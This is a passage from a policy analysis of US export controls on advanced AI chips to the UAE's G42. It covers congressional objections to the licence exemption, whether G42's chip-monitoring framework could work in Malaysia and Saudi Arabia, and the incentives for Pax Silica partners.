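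BIS could remove an American company from the list by amending the rule, so TNW overstates the protection when it calls US ownership the only structure that would not need renewing. US ownership could still bring large advantages. If BIS moved G42 to the American part of the list on its present terms, the company would gain access to STA, its subsidiaries would gain approval, and the expiry date would disappear. G42 would still have no duty to run the COP.

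BIS could instead use the April deadline to make the framework compulsory. It could renew G42's approval on condition that the company sends a full inventory every month, checks each chip's location every hour and admits an American inspector within a day of a serious alert. The approval could lapse automatically if G42 failed to meet these standards. BIS has a precedent in its Validated End User programme, which requires inventory records.

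BIS would also need enough staff to enforce such conditions. According to Legis1, the administration asked Congress in July to increase the bureau's budget by $215 million, which the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) says would double it.

### Objections in Congress

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on the day BIS announced the rule. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called it a "corrupt deal", citing Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, and demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testify.

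Warren makes a stronger case on export policy in her 5 August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Four international groups coordinate controls on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological, and conventional military technology. Warren writes that the UAE belongs to none of them, unlike every other country in A:5. BIS's table supports the claim about the UAE, whose entry is blank for all four groups. Membership would not prove that a country prevents smuggling, and BIS argues that the UAE has built a good control system of its own. But members accept common lists of what to control and share information about suspicious buyers. Warren considers this especially important for the UAE because smugglers have long used it as a transit point.

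Warren also cites a report that the administration overruled its own experts. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* attributes this to three former officials and two other people familiar with the matter. The staff's advice is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the warnings were or whether the safeguards at G42 would have addressed them. Warren asks Lutnick for any analysis of whether organisations linked to China's military could gain access to G42's chips. If Commerce has assessed the RTE or the COP, its answer should include that assessment.

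Another of Warren's claims rests on a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications indicated China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The intercepts are evidence of China's intentions, but they do not show that G42 agreed to help. She is wrong on one detail when she writes that G42 received licence-free access to chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology", because the rule gives it only the chips and related computing items.

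In a letter two weeks later, Reps. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked who made the decision, whether the White House told BIS to reclassify the UAE, and whether the State, Defense and Energy departments agreed. According to their letter, Kessler testified at the July hearing that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family, but did not answer when Kamlager-Dove asked about Lutnick. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply to either letter.

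Congress has since focused on Nvidia and China. International Business Times' *Nvidia Scandal Draws Congress Into China Chip Probe. Lutnick Agrees to Testify* (2026) reported on 13 November that Lutnick had agreed to testify about whether advanced chips reached Chinese companies and how well Commerce enforced its rules. On 3 December, The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026) still described the testimony as upcoming. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and whom Nvidia has since reinstated, appeared twice on Capitol Hill on 1 December, according to Emirates 24|7's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces US lawmakers over China links and chip exports* (2026).

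Congress does not appear to have voted on the UAE rule. When BIS announced it, The Edge Singapore reported that lawmakers were already considering several bills to tighten chip controls, over opposition from the White House and the chip industry. The Chip Security Act would come closest to making part of G42's plan compulsory, because it would require some way to confirm where exported chips are. It would not require G42 to record what the chips do or show those records to American officials.

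A law overturning G42's approval would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats will be able to apply pressure more easily by questioning Lutnick under oath about G42. They will have about three months to do so between taking control of Congress in January and the approval's expiry.

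## Using the framework in other countries

As of December 2026, a country that wanted to copy the Assurance Compute Framework would have little more than G42's general description to work from. G42 has called the framework a "replicable blueprint" since February, and Helberg told Congress it could spread across the Pax Silica countries. No other government or company appears to have announced that it is adopting the framework.

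### What another country would need

The first requirement is a published specification of how often each chip must respond to a location check, what a log entry must contain and how soon a company must report a failure. If every country had different rules, BIS would need separate software to read each country's records. G42 could publish such rules without revealing floor plans or other details that would help an attacker.

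The chips also have to support the checks. Nvidia's planned location tool may not cover its older models at first, and it would not work on other makers' chips. A scheme built around that tool would therefore miss some of the chips at Humain, the Saudi company that received the same chip allowance as G42. Humain also runs AMD's MI355X chips, which by August 2026 were serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

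Someone in government must then be able to read the results and act on them. BIS has too few staff overseas to do this everywhere, so local regulators would have to do much of it. They would need a list of the chips in their country and the power to enter data centres. Outside auditors could help once governments had a system for accrediting them. A shared system would be especially useful to small countries, because one accredited firm could work in several of them.

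Finally, the owner needs a reason to accept the cost, which is proportionally much higher for small companies. Suppose the staff, audits and secure records cost $2 million a year. At $45,000 a chip, G42's 35,000 GB300s would be worth about $1.6 billion, so the yearly cost would be 0.13 per cent of their value. For a company with 350 of the chips, it would be nearly 13 per cent. A small company would probably spend less than $2 million, but it would still need a compliance team and an auditor.

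### Malaysia's many data centres

G42 is unusually easy to monitor because it builds and runs its own data centres at a few large sites, and its chairman is influential in Abu Dhabi. In Malaysia's crowded market, by contrast, one company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may rent the computing. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, is a tenant in data centres. A landlord may control who enters the building without knowing who uses a tenant's servers.

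The number of companies also changes the arithmetic of inspections. Suppose 100 companies in Malaysia each had 350 GB300s, which would give the country the same 35,000 chips as G42. A random sample of 300 would still have a 95 per cent chance of revealing that 1 per cent of the total was missing. But the sampled chips would be spread across about 95 of the companies, so an inspector would have to make 95 visits. If the regulator wanted the same confidence about each company separately, the work would grow much more:

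| | One company with 35,000 chips | 100 companies with 350 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips to detect | 350 | 4 at any one company |
| Chips to inspect | about 300 | about 184 at each company, or 18,400 in all |
| Time at five minutes a chip | 25 hours | about 1,530 hours |

That is 38 working weeks for one person, not counting travel. Timed replies would save most of this effort, since a computer can query chips at 100 companies almost as easily as at one.

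Tracking use would be harder. BIS's November threshold, about 200 GB300s for Chinese-owned customers, applies to each data centre separately unless sites are linked. A Chinese company could therefore rent 190 chips from each of ten unrelated data centres, a total of 1,900, without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Splitting one large training run between ten sites would be slow, but the company could easily use the chips for smaller jobs or for running finished models. Each data centre's records would look acceptable on their own, so somebody would have to combine the records of ten competing businesses to discover the total.

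Malaysia does not yet have the basic records for this. Teoh reports that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres reveal their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners there for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. That cap would allow far more Chinese use than BIS's threshold does at a large site.

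On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country lacked the records to enforce American rules, so it had asked Washington who was importing Nvidia's advanced chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). An American list would help, but it might be as incomplete as Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed. Sales records may also name the first buyer rather than the company that now has the chips.

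Official visits have also caused confusion. Teoh writes that Megaspeed had cited a review by Malaysia's trade ministry in its defence, but the ministry now says that any visits to Speedmatrix's data centres were part of "regular monitoring" and did not clear the company. A published audit standard would have shown what officials checked on the visits.

Malaysia does have an advantage, because most of its planned capacity has not been built yet. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports Johari's figure of 117 data centres, with a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, which fits better with Teoh's figure of 1.4 gigawatts, only 6 per cent of that demand. The government could require an inventory and customer checks before the rest can open, which would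 be easier than adding them later.

### What the State Department has done

In January 2026, before G42 announced its plan, Helberg said partners in the American-led coalition, including those in the Gulf, would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to MEXC's *US will ‘trust but verify’ in Pax Silica AI coalition* (2026). The State Department does not appear to have published the standards.

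On 19 February, the State Department launched an export "concierge" service for Pax Silica signatories. Staff at about 270 diplomatic posts would help governments and companies buy American AI products, from chips and software to power and cooling systems. The service also aims to promote cryptographic verification, according to *State Department Launches AI Export ‘Concierge’ Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (Edwards, 2026). It began four days before G42's announcement, so Helberg's department was already recommending the general idea. But the service exists to help customers buy, and Edwards does not say that they must use verification to get that help.

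The department has more influence over safeguards through licensing. Helberg said it helps review every licence for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. During a review, a diplomat could ask for a monitoring requirement, and BIS could make it binding. The department loses that opportunity when a buyer, such as G42, no longer needs a licence.

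In August the department offered up to $50 million for a platform to certify and trace shipments of chips and other AI goods, starting with Panama's ports and customs service. It would extend the platform to other partners if the pilot went well, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the platform would use cryptographic checks on shipments and speed up customs for qualifying shipments. Applicants had eight days and could propose their own technical standards. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the money or started work.

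The Panama project is the closest thing to an official effort to spread cryptographic tracking, but it would cover different risks from G42's framework. The project could show that a crate of servers reached the right port with the right paperwork. G42's plan starts after the servers are installed and is meant to show who uses them. To follow a chip from the factory to its final customer, a country would need both systems, and they would have to identify each chip in the same way.

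Pax Silica could provide the common specification. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by June, although critics complain that it is non-binding. On 15 November the United States, the UAE and eight other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco that proposes five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. That group would be a sensible choice to write the rules for location checks and usage records. According to Bureaucracy Times, the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Malaysia signed it.

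### Humain's terms

Humain is the closest comparison to G42 because it is also a state-backed Gulf company with large ambitions. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the conditions on both companies' chips in a single sentence but published neither set, so they may differ. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the requirements a "vague mandate" and wants Commerce to publish them. Publishing them would help other countries more than praising G42 does, because those countries would learn what Washington accepts.

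According to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, Saudi and American officials negotiated over where to store Humain's chips, who could access them, which network they would join and how Washington would oversee their operation. The United States prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres. Saudi Arabia accepted the need for safeguards but rejected any arrangement that compromised its "technological sovereignty". The article names no source for these terms. It puts the purchase at nearly 18,000 chips, about half the number Commerce approved, so it may describe an earlier stage of the talks.

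The reported terms resemble G42's RTE but do not include a live shared view or cryptographic records of use, and Humain does not appear to have announced either. The Saudi objection suggests this is because a government that wants computing power in order to be independent may accept American inspectors more easily than a permanent American view of its systems.

Humain has kept growing without such a scheme. In October 2026 it expanded its Nvidia computing by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

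Humain may be copying G42's ownership plan. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates said Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington" (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). That arrangement is attractive because of the UAE's new export status, which Saudi Arabia lacks. Humain also hopes to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A listing would require audited accounts, but financial auditors do not normally check where chips are or who rents them.

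For now, Humain's promises may be easier to enforce than G42's, even though G42 has promised more, because Humain still needs licences.

### What partners have to gain

Helberg's idea makes sense if better safeguards lead to easier access. If G42 receives chips faster because it built a good monitoring system, governments in other countries have a reason to build one too. Chip owners would gain sales, Washington would gain information, and companies that refused monitoring would lose business to those that agreed to it.

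The UAE's experience only weakly supports this. G42 gained licence-free access less than five months after it announced the framework, but BIS justified the change mainly on military and commercial grounds. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek similar treatment, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over them. They could reasonably cite their own investments and military cooperation without offering any monitoring. If they succeeded, the UAE's example would have spread the exemption without the framework.

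American rules also make access depend more on who the buyer is than on how well it protects the chips. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter files reports.

| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced AI chips in December 2026? | Public requirement to track their use? |
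|---|---|---|
| G42 in the UAE | No, until at least April 2027 | None |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Security and reporting conditions, unpublished |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Depends on the licence |
| American company in Malaysia | Generally no | None, but the exporter must file reports |

A Malaysian company that copied every part of G42's framework would still need a licence, while a nearby American competitor with ordinary security would not. BIS might approve the Malaysian company more quickly because of its safeguards, but the rule does not guarantee this.

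Singapore's case will not encourage other partners, because it shows that joining Pax Silica does not guarantee easier access to AI chips. Singapore was one of the first countries to join, and it signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November, the date on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release about the new rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule describes Singapore and the other four countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS had grounds for concern, since Megaspeed is based in Singapore.

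Washington may want political loyalty from its partners as well as security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that a draft American letter in August warned 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. A country that trades heavily with China might accept location checks but refuse that condition.

Punishment has produced quicker results than rewards. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. In response, Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to host or serve them, Mustaffa reports. Banks had already become cautious. Executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and one said that "no lender will touch you" once Washington opens an investigation. A bank that demanded an outside audit before lending could persuade a small data centre to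 accept monitoring even if BIS offered it nothing. But a company that expects to lose its funding if it reports 12 missing chips has a strong reason not to report them.

In his October 2025 letter, Cotton suggested that Malaysia and the United States reward the use of anti-diversion features more directly, by giving chips that have them priority customs clearance. The benefit would be modest, but a company could get it only by using the safeguard. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, would make the larger benefits conditional too. It argues that Commerce should introduce strict physical and cyber safeguards before starting new export programmes, and favour close allies with a good record of cooperation.

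Any system that treats some partners better than others will cause resentment. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that the UAE, India and Singapore all objected to being placed in the Diffusion Rule's second tier. BIS could reduce the resentment by publishing the safeguards it wants and letting any company that passes an independent audit qualify for faster licences. Malaysia's smaller data centres might then share an auditor and a monitoring service, since few of them could afford to build what G42 has promised.
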